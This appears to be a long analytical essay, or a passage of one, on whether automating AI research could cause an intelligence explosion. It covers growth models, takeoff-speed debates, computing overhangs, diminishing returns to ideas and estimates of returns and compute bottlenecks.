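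If a machine improves from one mistake in every ten tasks to one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, its average run between mistakes lengthens from ten tasks to a hundred to a thousand. Its success rate rises from 90 percent to 99 to 99.9. If it stopped making mistakes, the average run would become infinite, while the success rate would reach 100 percent. Ord compares this with the infinity that the first mathematical description of a black hole contained at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

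METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, which is somewhat like how long it can work between mistakes. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI could reliably do the kinds of task in the test at any length. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality. Forecasters who extrapolate the time horizon to the date it becomes infinite are therefore predicting something narrower than superintelligence.

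In models where more efficient software lets the same chips run ever more AI researchers, the workforce also grows without necessarily becoming more intelligent. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He treats it as a lower bound, because the workforce could also spend some time making AI more intelligent. But he suspects that even with unlimited computing power, current methods might remain weak in areas where nobody can score answers automatically.

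### A spread of dates

The equation gives a single time, 16.65 months, because it treats progress as smooth. Li and colleagues instead model progress as separate ideas that arrive at random moments. Each idea multiplies A by a fixed amount, and better software brings the next idea sooner on average. They find that randomness affects when an explosion happens in this model, but not whether it happens, which still depends only on whether r is above 1.

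The size of the ideas matters a great deal, as their results for ε = 0.39 show. The second column gives the range that contains the date 90 percent of the time, and the last two columns are for a test described below. All times are in months.

| Gain from each idea | Range of dates | Average date | Ideas needed to detect acceleration | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 | 16.7 | 130 | 10.1 |
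| 10% | 13.4–21.0 | 17.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 100% (doubling) | 9.7–31.9 | 19.0 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 6.9–57.0 | 25.2 | 5 | 0.3 |

The date of an explosion is fairly predictable if progress consists of many small ideas, because early and late arrivals average out. Luck matters much more if progress depends on a few big ideas. If each idea brings a tenfold improvement, there is a 20 percent chance of an explosion within a year and a real chance of waiting more than four years.

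Li and colleagues prove that the remaining wait, measured in current doubling times, has the same distribution at every stage. With doubling-sized ideas, the average wait is 4.2 doubling times, with a 90 percent range from 2.1 to 7.1. The forecast's percentage error therefore stays the same as the date approaches, whether the average remaining wait is four years or four weeks.

A government that needs twelve months to prepare, and wants to be 95 percent sure of having them, must start while AI's doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it would already be too late for the government to be that sure.

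So far this treats ε as known, but people are unsure of it, and values near zero produce extremely long waits. Li and colleagues try a range of values for r, mostly from 0.73 to 2.09. When r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten. Doubling the wait again would roughly halve the chance again. The chance of a long wait falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite, even though every explosion in the calculation comes at a finite date.

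A feedback loop can therefore produce an explosion that comes late. Giving only the median would also hide most of the risk of being wrong, because errors on the late side can be many times larger than those on the early side.

Li and colleagues also study a fixed delay between having an idea and using it, by letting the number of AI researchers depend on how good the software was some months earlier. In this model, any constant delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r. This agrees with Ord's result, because a constant delay keeps the generation time from shrinking to zero.

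Growth is still fast with a delay. If the delay is three months and r is unchanged, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had improved 100-fold would reach 10,000-fold about six months later and 100 million-fold about six months after that. The proof assumes that every gain passes through the delay. A faster loop running alongside it, such as AI that improves its own tools overnight, would need a separate analysis.

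### How soon could anyone tell?

If the early stages of an explosion look like steady growth, it matters how long an observer has to wait to tell them apart. Li and colleagues set up a test that favours the observer. Ideas either arrive at a constant average rate, which is steady growth, or come faster after every idea, which leads to an explosion. The observer sees every idea and knows the original rate and the exact size of any acceleration. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer must decide which process produced them.

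When the acceleration per idea is small, the number of ideas needed is about

n* ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ measures how much each idea speeds up the arrival of the next, and equals ε × ln(1 + h) for ideas that improve AI by a fraction h. z depends on the error rate the observer will accept, and is 1.645 for 5 percent.

If ideas are worth 10 percent each and ε = 0.39, then ℓ is 0.037, and each idea makes the next ones come about 3.8 percent faster. The observer needs about 29 ideas to decide according to the formula, and 30 according to the exact calculation. Those 30 ideas take 11.4 months on average, about two-thirds of the expected 17.0 months to the explosion. By then ideas are arriving three times as fast as at the start.

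The exponent of −2/3 comes from the way evidence builds up. The first few waiting times are almost the same under both hypotheses, so they provide very little evidence. Later ones differ more and more, so the total evidence grows with the cube of the number of ideas. The observer therefore needs only 130 ideas when each is worth 1 percent, and can decide with 60 percent of the expected time left. When each idea is worth a doubling, nine are enough, but more than 90 percent of the expected time has passed by then.

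It would therefore help to know which row of the table is closest to real AI research. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That suggests the upper rows are closer, and in those rows warning comes earlier. But Li and colleagues admit that their "idea" doesn't correspond directly to anything countable.

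A real observer, who wouldn't know the original rate, would do worse than the one in the test. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that such an observer might need about 1.6 times as many ideas. In the 10 percent case, more than four-fifths of the time would have passed before the observer had that many. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of ideas would be enough. Counting ideas is also difficult. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them in October because someone had found a sign error.

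Ord shows more generally that no set of measurements over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, unless one assumes the form of the equation in advance. Whether a process reaches a singularity depends on its behaviour at every level of ability, including levels far above any yet seen. Slow growth can speed up later, and fast growth can run into a limit. Ord would still count measured returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as some evidence against.

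For most purposes, this matters less than it seems to. A government needs to know whether the next 1,000-fold gain in ability will take five years or one, not whether ability would reach infinity. Recent measurements can help predict that, provided they come from a period when AI was already doing much of the research.

### What a steady line can show

That proviso matters because most of the existing trend lines come from years when people did nearly all the work. Suppose AI now contributes 1 percent as much research effort as a company's human staff, and its contribution doubles every six months. After two years it adds 16 percent, which the company could easily mistake for the effect of ordinary hiring. After three and a half years it adds 128 percent, and AI is doing more than half the research. For the first two years the trend would look steady whether ε was 0.39 or −0.39, because AI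 would have added too little research effort for the feedback to show.

A steady line from such a period is therefore equally poor evidence for and against a coming explosion. A forecaster can use it to estimate when the threshold will be reached, if they have chosen the right quantity and know roughly how far it must rise. That date would be later if the trend bent downwards, and later still if computing or spending stalled.

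Steady progress is more informative once AI does most of the research. If computing power then stayed fixed and each doubling took the same time, either ε would be close to zero or the rounds would already have reached their minimum length. The two cases are easy to tell apart by comparing the growth rate with the rate when AI took over. If ε were close to zero, the rate would be about the same, whereas in Ord's sequence AI settles into steady growth at machine speed only after a period of rapid acceleration.

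## Would a later explosion be faster or slower?

A delay could change the takeoff speed of an intelligence explosion, meaning how fast AI would improve once the explosion had begun. The world will probably have far more computing power in 2045 than in 2028, which is a reason to expect a later explosion to be faster. But whatever held AI back until 2045 might continue to slow its progress afterwards.

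### Hardware that waits for software

Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge all expected that once a computer as powerful as a brain was cheap, people would probably write human-level AI for it within about two decades. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked what would happen if the software took much longer.

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of the argument, Anders Sandberg notes that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights, which don't come much faster when more people look for them. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve no more than a thousand people working for ten.

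Suppose running one AI researcher as capable as a person takes a $100 million machine, a laboratory has $100 million to spend, and the price of computing halves every two years. If the software is ready today, the laboratory can run one AI researcher now, two in two years, and about a thousand in twenty. If the software takes twenty years to write, the same budget will buy about a thousand AI researchers on the day it is finished.

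In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom call this stock of cheap computing power a computing overhang. Whoever had the AI software could copy it onto the available machines until AIs outnumbered people. The extra hardware could also make each AI faster. Salamon (2011) points out that a brain runs at a fixed speed, while software runs faster on a better computer.

Sandberg concludes that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early explosion that at first grows only as fast as hardware does, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth.

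If he is right, the critics' claim that AI lacks some essential idea is a reason to expect an explosion later and with less warning. Decades of disappointment would leave few people prepared for it. Sandberg considered whether someone should slow chip improvement to keep the overhang small, but doubted that anyone would want to.

### Why a late explosion might be slow

Sandberg's explanation of the delay weakens his conclusion. If ten thousand people can't find an insight much sooner than a thousand can, a thousand copies of an AI researcher may not help much either. Copies that think faster than people would help more, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

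There may also be no overhang left by the time AI reaches human level. In *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one participant asks why anyone would build a human-level AI on very little hardware if more hardware was cheap and useful. The same participant questions Bostrom's idea that a new AI could learn quickly by reading the internet, since it would probably have read most of the internet on the way to human level. Another participant says such overhangs could speed up AI once but couldn't keep it accelerating.

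Recent AI development supports that objection. Developers trained today's language models on much of the public internet long before those models could do research, and AI companies buy all the advanced chips they can get. A defender of the overhang can reply that the right software might not work at all until somebody finds the last piece. But then the defender has to explain why AI would improve so suddenly, and the overhang can't explain that.

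Modern AI has a different overhang, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten chips to run. When training ends, the same chips can run 10,000 copies. Having that many copies would speed up an explosion in 2028 as well as one in 2045, so an early explosion might be faster than Sandberg expected.

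How much hardware accumulates also depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a company has enough hardware today to run 100 human-level AI researchers but lacks the software. The table shows how many it could run if the software arrived later, using Genewein and colleagues' growth rates of 1.5-fold a year for computing power per dollar and 2.5-fold a year for spending.

| Software arrives | Both trends continue | Spending stays flat |
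|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 |
| In 5 years | 74,000 | 760 |
| In 10 years | 55 million | 5,800 |

These figures assume that the computing each AI needs stays the same. If the software comes five years late because each human-level AI researcher needs 1,000 times more computing than expected, the company can run only 74 of them, even if both trends continue. A delay caused by a missing idea would therefore leave a large overhang, whereas one caused by a shortage of chips or by AI needing more computing than expected would leave little or none.

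### Gradual or sudden

The overhang argument treats the arrival of human-level AI as a single event. The AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have disagreed for years about whether it would be one. Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Christiano argued for a slow one in *Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky draws on human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees haven't built a fraction of a space programme. A modest improvement in design might therefore produce an enormous jump in what a mind can do. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting apes for skill at science, while AI companies work directly on making AI useful at every stage. They will build a mediocre AI researcher before an excellent one, and the mediocre one will already speed up research. As a test, he predicted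 that the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one. (At recent growth rates it takes about twenty.)

"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name for Christiano's view, because the view implies that AI changes the world earlier. If AI systems that are mediocre at research speed up AI development, excellent ones also arrive sooner.

The two sides can describe the same process differently, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose AI does its share of research tasks instantly, and people move to the tasks that remain. When AI does 20 percent of the tasks, research goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50 percent it goes twice as fast, at 90 percent ten times, and at 99 percent a hundred times. The acceleration starts years before AI can do everything, as Christiano says, but most of it comes at the end.

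Tom Davidson's compute-centric model quantifies the gradual view. It uses the human brain to estimate the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do only 20 percent of those tasks, weighted by their economic value, would take 10,000 times less. As effective compute grows across that gap, AI takes over more of the research on software and chips, which makes effective compute grow faster. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that the model uses a growth equation from the same family as Jones's to convert research effort into better software.

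If effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years without help from AI. If spending on computing had stopped growing, so that effective compute rose only 4.5-fold a year, it would take about six years. Help from AI would shorten both periods. In this model, slower growth in computing both delays the start of the takeoff and lengthens it.

Events in 2026 fit Christiano's account of the early stages. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people were still running the research. But a gradual start doesn't guarantee a long takeoff. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. On a podcast that Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November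 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he saw "a reasonable chance" that AI would be much better than humans at almost everything within a year.

### Early and fast, late and slow

In the AI Futures Project's simulations, earlier explosions tend to be faster. The group compares how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes with how long the previous one took, once AI has automated the work and only its judgment about experiments is improving. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the last. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that in the December 2025 model, doubling times shrank at least that quickly in 17 percent of all simulations and in 35 percent of those in which AI mastered coding in 2027.

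One reason for the correlation is that the same conditions affect both stages. If automation speeds up research a lot, it brings the milestone forward and shortens what follows. But the correlation is also partly an assumption, because the forecasters specified that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at choosing experiments.

Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right. Part of him suspects that a late takeoff would be "extremely fast", because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. He also expects the first methods that work to use computing power inefficiently, which would leave AI researchers plenty of easy improvements.

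By a simpler calculation, a later takeoff would be slower. The AI Futures Project calculated that if events kept to 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's takeoff would start later and last about eighteen months instead of twelve, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The group has since found reasons to doubt both very fast and very slow takeoffs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds to the model the time a company needs to retrain its AI models before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still leaves out AI that speeds up chip design and manufacturing. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

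A correlation across simulations doesn't mean that delaying AI would slow the takeoff. The simulations with late dates are mostly ones in which AI research is difficult, and a government that postpones the research doesn't make it harder. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until security and safety research catch up. If the companies kept buying chips during the pause, they would build the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described.

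### Soon or much later

AI has improved quickly partly because companies have spent much more on computing every year, and that can't go on for long. If this spending starts at half a percent of the world's output and grows 2.5-fold a year while the economy barely grows, it will reach about 3 percent of output after two years, 20 percent after four and more than the entire output after six.

Revenue has a similar ceiling. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI companies had a combined revenue of about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, growing about fourfold annually. On that trend it would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, by about the end of 2031. Either the growth slows before then or AI will be doing most of the world's work by then.

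So AI may reach the crucial milestones while spending is still rising fast, or it may have to reach them after spending growth has slowed sharply. The table shows how many years from now different improvements in effective compute would arrive if it grew tenfold a year for the next four years and then followed one of three paths. In the last column, progress in chips and algorithms also slows, perhaps because researchers can't afford ever larger experiments.

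| Improvement needed | Tenfold growth continues | Spending stops growing (4.5-fold a year) | Everything slows (twofold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000-fold | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100,000-fold | 5 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Million-fold | 6 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| 100 million-fold | 8 | 10.1 | 17.3 |

Underestimating the requirement tenfold makes a forecast one year too early before the slowdown, but more than three years too early afterwards in the last column. A forecast can therefore have a near median and a very long tail. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent only by 2085.

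In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that a year of slow progress might make it less confident about the date, because its uncertainty would then spread across later years, when computing and the research workforce grow more slowly. If the milestones haven't arrived by the early 2030s, forecasters would probably need to move their dates back by more than the length of the delay so far.

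Estimates of when the slowdown will come are rough. Genewein and colleagues think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, citing investment in power generation and very large data centres. They consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by then. They also cite an estimate that high-quality training text will run out later this decade, although AI may be able to generate its own training data. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano says that the current pace can't last indefinitely, but that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years. He thinks another ten years of progress is reasonably likely. He was speaking about AI development as a whole, and neither forecast gives separate dates for shortages of power, chips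 or money.

The slowdown might also do less damage than the last column suggests. Even if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms could keep cutting the cost of a given AI task about fourfold a year, by Genewein and colleagues' estimate. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Companies could then afford to run today's best AI on an enormous scale, including for AI research, without building larger data centres. But the savings might not carry over to a new kind of AI, because some come from refining the present kind.

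### Superhuman AI without an explosion

Some people think it matters little whether there is an explosion. If AI keeps improving at its present rate, it should surpass people at most kinds of work within a fairly small number of years. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Few people would call those three years an intelligence explosion. Even smooth improvement may affect the economy suddenly, since an industry often adopts a technology in a rush once it becomes good enough to pay for itself.

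On this view, slowing AI down wouldn't do much to address the risk of an explosion either. Halving the pace would move an explosion due in 2028 to about 2030, or one due in 2032 to about 2037. Safety research would gain a few years but fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

The forecasts support the first half of this argument. Christiano said in a Toronto talk that, if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that are better than the best humans at everything. One extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues assumes that progress keeps its recent pace and gets no further boost from automation. It still predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty.

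The second half is weaker, because a few years could matter a lot. Christiano worries that AI companies' security is so poor that a dangerous system would be stolen if they delayed releasing it, and that those in charge might not notice in time that things were going wrong. Companies and governments could fix some of that in two years, but would have trouble doing it in two months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz rejects any plan that depends on AI arriving after 2027, and also any plan that fails if AI takes longer, because small differences in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically.

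The shape of the curve mainly determines how much time people have to react. In the growth model that starts with AI doubling every 4.5 months, steady growth takes 30 months to get from a tenfold improvement to a thousandfold one, and another 45 months to reach a millionfold. With ε at 0.39, the first step takes less than six months and the second about one month. A government that responded a year after the tenfold mark would act eighteen months before the thousandfold mark under steady growth, but about six months after it in an explosion.

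## Do diminishing returns rule an explosion out?

AI could take over all of AI research and still not cause an intelligence explosion. Each improvement makes AI better at research, but it also uses up an idea, and the next idea may be harder to find. If new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress slows down even as AI improves.

Thorstad builds his criticism of the thesis on this possibility. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. But he doubts that improving themselves would take them orders of magnitude further at an accelerating rate. He thinks defenders of this claim have the burden of proof and haven't met it, though he doesn't call such growth impossible.

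### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad gives the thesis a low probability until somebody produces strong evidence for it, because few quantities have ever grown at an accelerating rate for long. The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine how low the probability should be. Someone who thinks of world population, which stopped following von Foerster's curve, will start with a lower probability than someone who thinks of the world economy, which took many centuries to double before the industrial revolution and now doubles in about twenty years.

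His most important argument compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easiest fish first, so later catches take longer. Drug companies won approval for more than forty medicines per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

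The example closest to AI comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the research behind Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings continued from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to sustain them grew eighteenfold. Thorstad expects AI researchers to have the same trouble, because good ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. He allows that AI would cope much better with one reason human researchers slow down, which is that they have more and more to learn before they can contribute.

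Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt, because a few steps that stay slow can hold up a whole process. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which few people expect to be built thousands of times faster. Physics also limits hardware, since the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits are good reasons to think that an explosion would end, but weaker reasons to think that it would end early or that it couldn't start with software alone.

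Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and Thorstad finds it implausible that computers had become that much more intelligent.

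That comparison is a good argument against treating computing power as a measure of intelligence. The evidence from chess is less clear, because a steady gain in Elo points is also an exponential gain in the odds of winning. The thesis requires each gain in intelligence to help enough with finding the next, so intelligence doesn't have to grow in proportion to anything.

### The older brakes

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument in 2011. They said that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, and they called this effect the complexity brake. They were thinking mainly of the human brain, which has many structures that evolution shaped separately. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be much simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes,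 far too few to specify every connection.

Much of that exchange no longer matters, because developers built today's AI without first working out how the brain works. But the brake argument has returned, this time about engineering. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that models will become central to AI development, but that friction will prevent runaway self-improvement. He expects more of the work to be lost or repeated as companies add agents and computing power.

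François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC tests, argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science, for example, produces better instruments and software, which help scientists do more science. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. He also argued that what a mind can achieve depends largely on the tools and culture around it.

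Yudkowsky replied in an essay for MIRI, the AI safety institute he co-founded. He aimed only to show that Chollet's arguments against an explosion were invalid, not to prove that one would happen. The comparison with science has an obvious weakness, since science has improved almost everything scientists use except their brains, while AI research would improve the researchers as well.

Other critics appeal to the S-curve. Bacteria in a dish multiply until they run short of food, and *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that feedback loops in general sooner or later meet a limiting factor. This is almost certainly true of AI, but an explosion could still happen before the limit takes hold. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been used up. If the limit is a million times today's level, the growth rate will have fallen by only 13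 percent after 17 doublings.

The thesis is in more trouble if the feedback is real but weak. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses chess as its model, because adding computing power there yields smaller and smaller gains. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows roughly as T × log T. Machines would keep getting better at improving themselves, but their intelligence would grow only about fifteenfold between T = 100 and T = 1,000. The post considers returns like these very plausible for the design of machines, while admitting that nobody can be sure. Their plausibility is enough to refute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

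### What Chalmers and Bostrom leave unproved

Thorstad also argues that the best-known philosophical defences of the Singularity thesis don't support the growth they assume. Chalmers, for example, backs his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their ability to design things was fairly small, but that Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important.

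Thorstad objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that intelligence isn't the same as skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections are fair, and they leave the proportionality thesis without much evidence, although it could still be true.

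Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is more detailed. He calculates the speed of improvement by dividing the effort that goes into improving AI by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If an AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that every improvement makes the next one easier. Once AI does most of the work, the speed of improvement is proportional to I². In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

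He bases his claim of falling recalcitrance on history. If the capacity of AI systems doubled every 18 months with constant effort, improving them must have been getting easier. Thorstad answers that chips improved at about that rate but intelligence didn't, and that the effort behind the chips grew eighteenfold.

Thorstad thinks Bostrom's remaining arguments are no stronger. Some describe ordinary improvements, such as training AI on a larger library, but humanity already has that library and hasn't become superintelligent. Others only suppose that one brilliant piece of programming might be enough. The historical criticism is the most damaging because it removes Bostrom's reason for expecting research to get easier, though an explosion doesn't require that.

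### How ideas can get harder and growth still explode

Suppose every doubling in the quality of AI software makes the next doubling take 50 percent more research. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and so do twice as much research a month. Each doubling then takes 75 percent as long as the one before. If each doubling instead tripled the research needed for the next, each would take 50 percent longer than the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion.

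The returns ratio r expresses the same comparison, and growth explodes in the standard model only if r is above 1.

Moore's law shows how much difference this makes. When research effort and its results both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the results divided by the growth rate of the effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. Thorstad cites these figures as evidence of diminishing returns, but with r that high, there would have been an explosion if every doubling of transistors had also doubled research effort. That didn't happen because there was no software that could use the extra transistors to do the research.

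Across the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues found much steeper diminishing returns, with an r of about one-third. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity therefore can't tell us whether diminishing returns rule out an explosion. We need to know whether AI research is more like chipmaking or the rest of the economy.

Even with r above 1, the explosion could fail if companies used their AI for work other than research. Li and colleagues calculate how fast the share of AI effort devoted to research would have to shrink, as software improves, to prevent an explosion. With r at 1.39, a fall of about 18 percent at each software doubling would be enough. A company under pressure to serve paying customers might let the share fall that fast, but one that expected an explosion would have a strong reason not to.

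### Estimating r for AI

Researchers can estimate r for AI in the same way as for chips, but they lack a good measure of research effort. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. If research effort doubles every year, r is 1.6, and if it quadruples, r is 0.8. The number of researchers, the money spent on them and the computing power they use for experiments have grown at different rates, so the choice of measure can determine whether r is above or below 1.

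Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared ways of making such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Some of their best data came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record the changes they propose and test them over thousands of games. Erdil and his colleagues estimated r for Stockfish at about 0.8. Their estimates for some other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1 but very uncertain.

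Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from evidence of this kind that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In a later paper, also published by the research group Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The width of that range reflects how little anyone knows. At its lower end, AI progress would slow down quickly, and at its upper end, each doubling would take much less time than the last.

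The highest-profile estimate comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Its central values are 1.40 for λ, the returns to effort, and 1.01 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so r is about 1.39.

The figure for λ is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the research workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Economists more often use a value of 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would fall just below 1.

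But changing λ alone may be wrong, because past growth in software and effort mainly constrains the ratio between λ and β, and many pairs of values fit the same record. If λ were 0.7 and β about 0.5, r would still be 1.39. A critic who thinks λ is too high therefore also has to show that the ratio is too high.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) also fitted a model of recursive self-improvement. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each further unit of progress required more research spending. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. In the equation, though, this means only that β is above zero. Growth in research spending also overstates growth in research effort when companies bid up the pay of a few specialists.

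| Estimate | What it covers | r | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | About 5 | More transistors don't mean more researchers |
| Bloom and colleagues | The American economy | About 0.3 | Mixes AI-like research with everything else |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | The chess program Stockfish | About 0.8 | A single, narrow program |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Rests largely on judgement |
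| Chan and colleagues | AI software | 1.39 | Very high returns to extra researchers |

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Parker Whitfill say they think the model is reasonable but that problems arise when people apply it to AI. A laboratory could learn a good deal by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power, or different numbers of agents, and comparing what they achieve. Statistics about how much companies use AI can't replace such a test. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers, but Li and colleagues point out that this measures activity, not research effort or r.

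Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies to all these estimates. Each describes one stretch of past progress, and an explosion requires r to stay above 1 through many more doublings. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits would eventually push r below 1. If that happened after three doublings, the result would be a brief spurt, but if it happened after thirty, software would already have improved about a billionfold.

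### Can AI researchers replace chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of computing power. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would grow far faster than the number of chips. Whether the explosion could continue would then depend largely on how well extra thinking can make up for experiments there aren't enough chips to run.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. The higher σ is, the more easily one replaces the other. A common formula for total research effort is

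E = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if L and C both start at 1 and C stays fixed.

| Growth in AI researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
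| Million-fold | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the effort, and an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible. With σ at 1, effort grows as the square root of the number of researchers, which halves r and reduces Chan and colleagues' value from 1.39 to about 0.7. With σ at 2, a limited supply of chips would slow the start of an explosion but wouldn't prevent it.

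In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all the computing power available for research, σ was 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of chips would hardly hold research back. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models each company could run, σ was about −0.1, effectively zero, which suggests that nothing can make up for such a shortage.

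The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small models, better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips, and the bottleneck eases as software improves. But if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers have to test them at nearly full size, and their supply of chips limits how many of those tests they can run. Smarter AI might waste fewer tests, but it would still have to run at least one.

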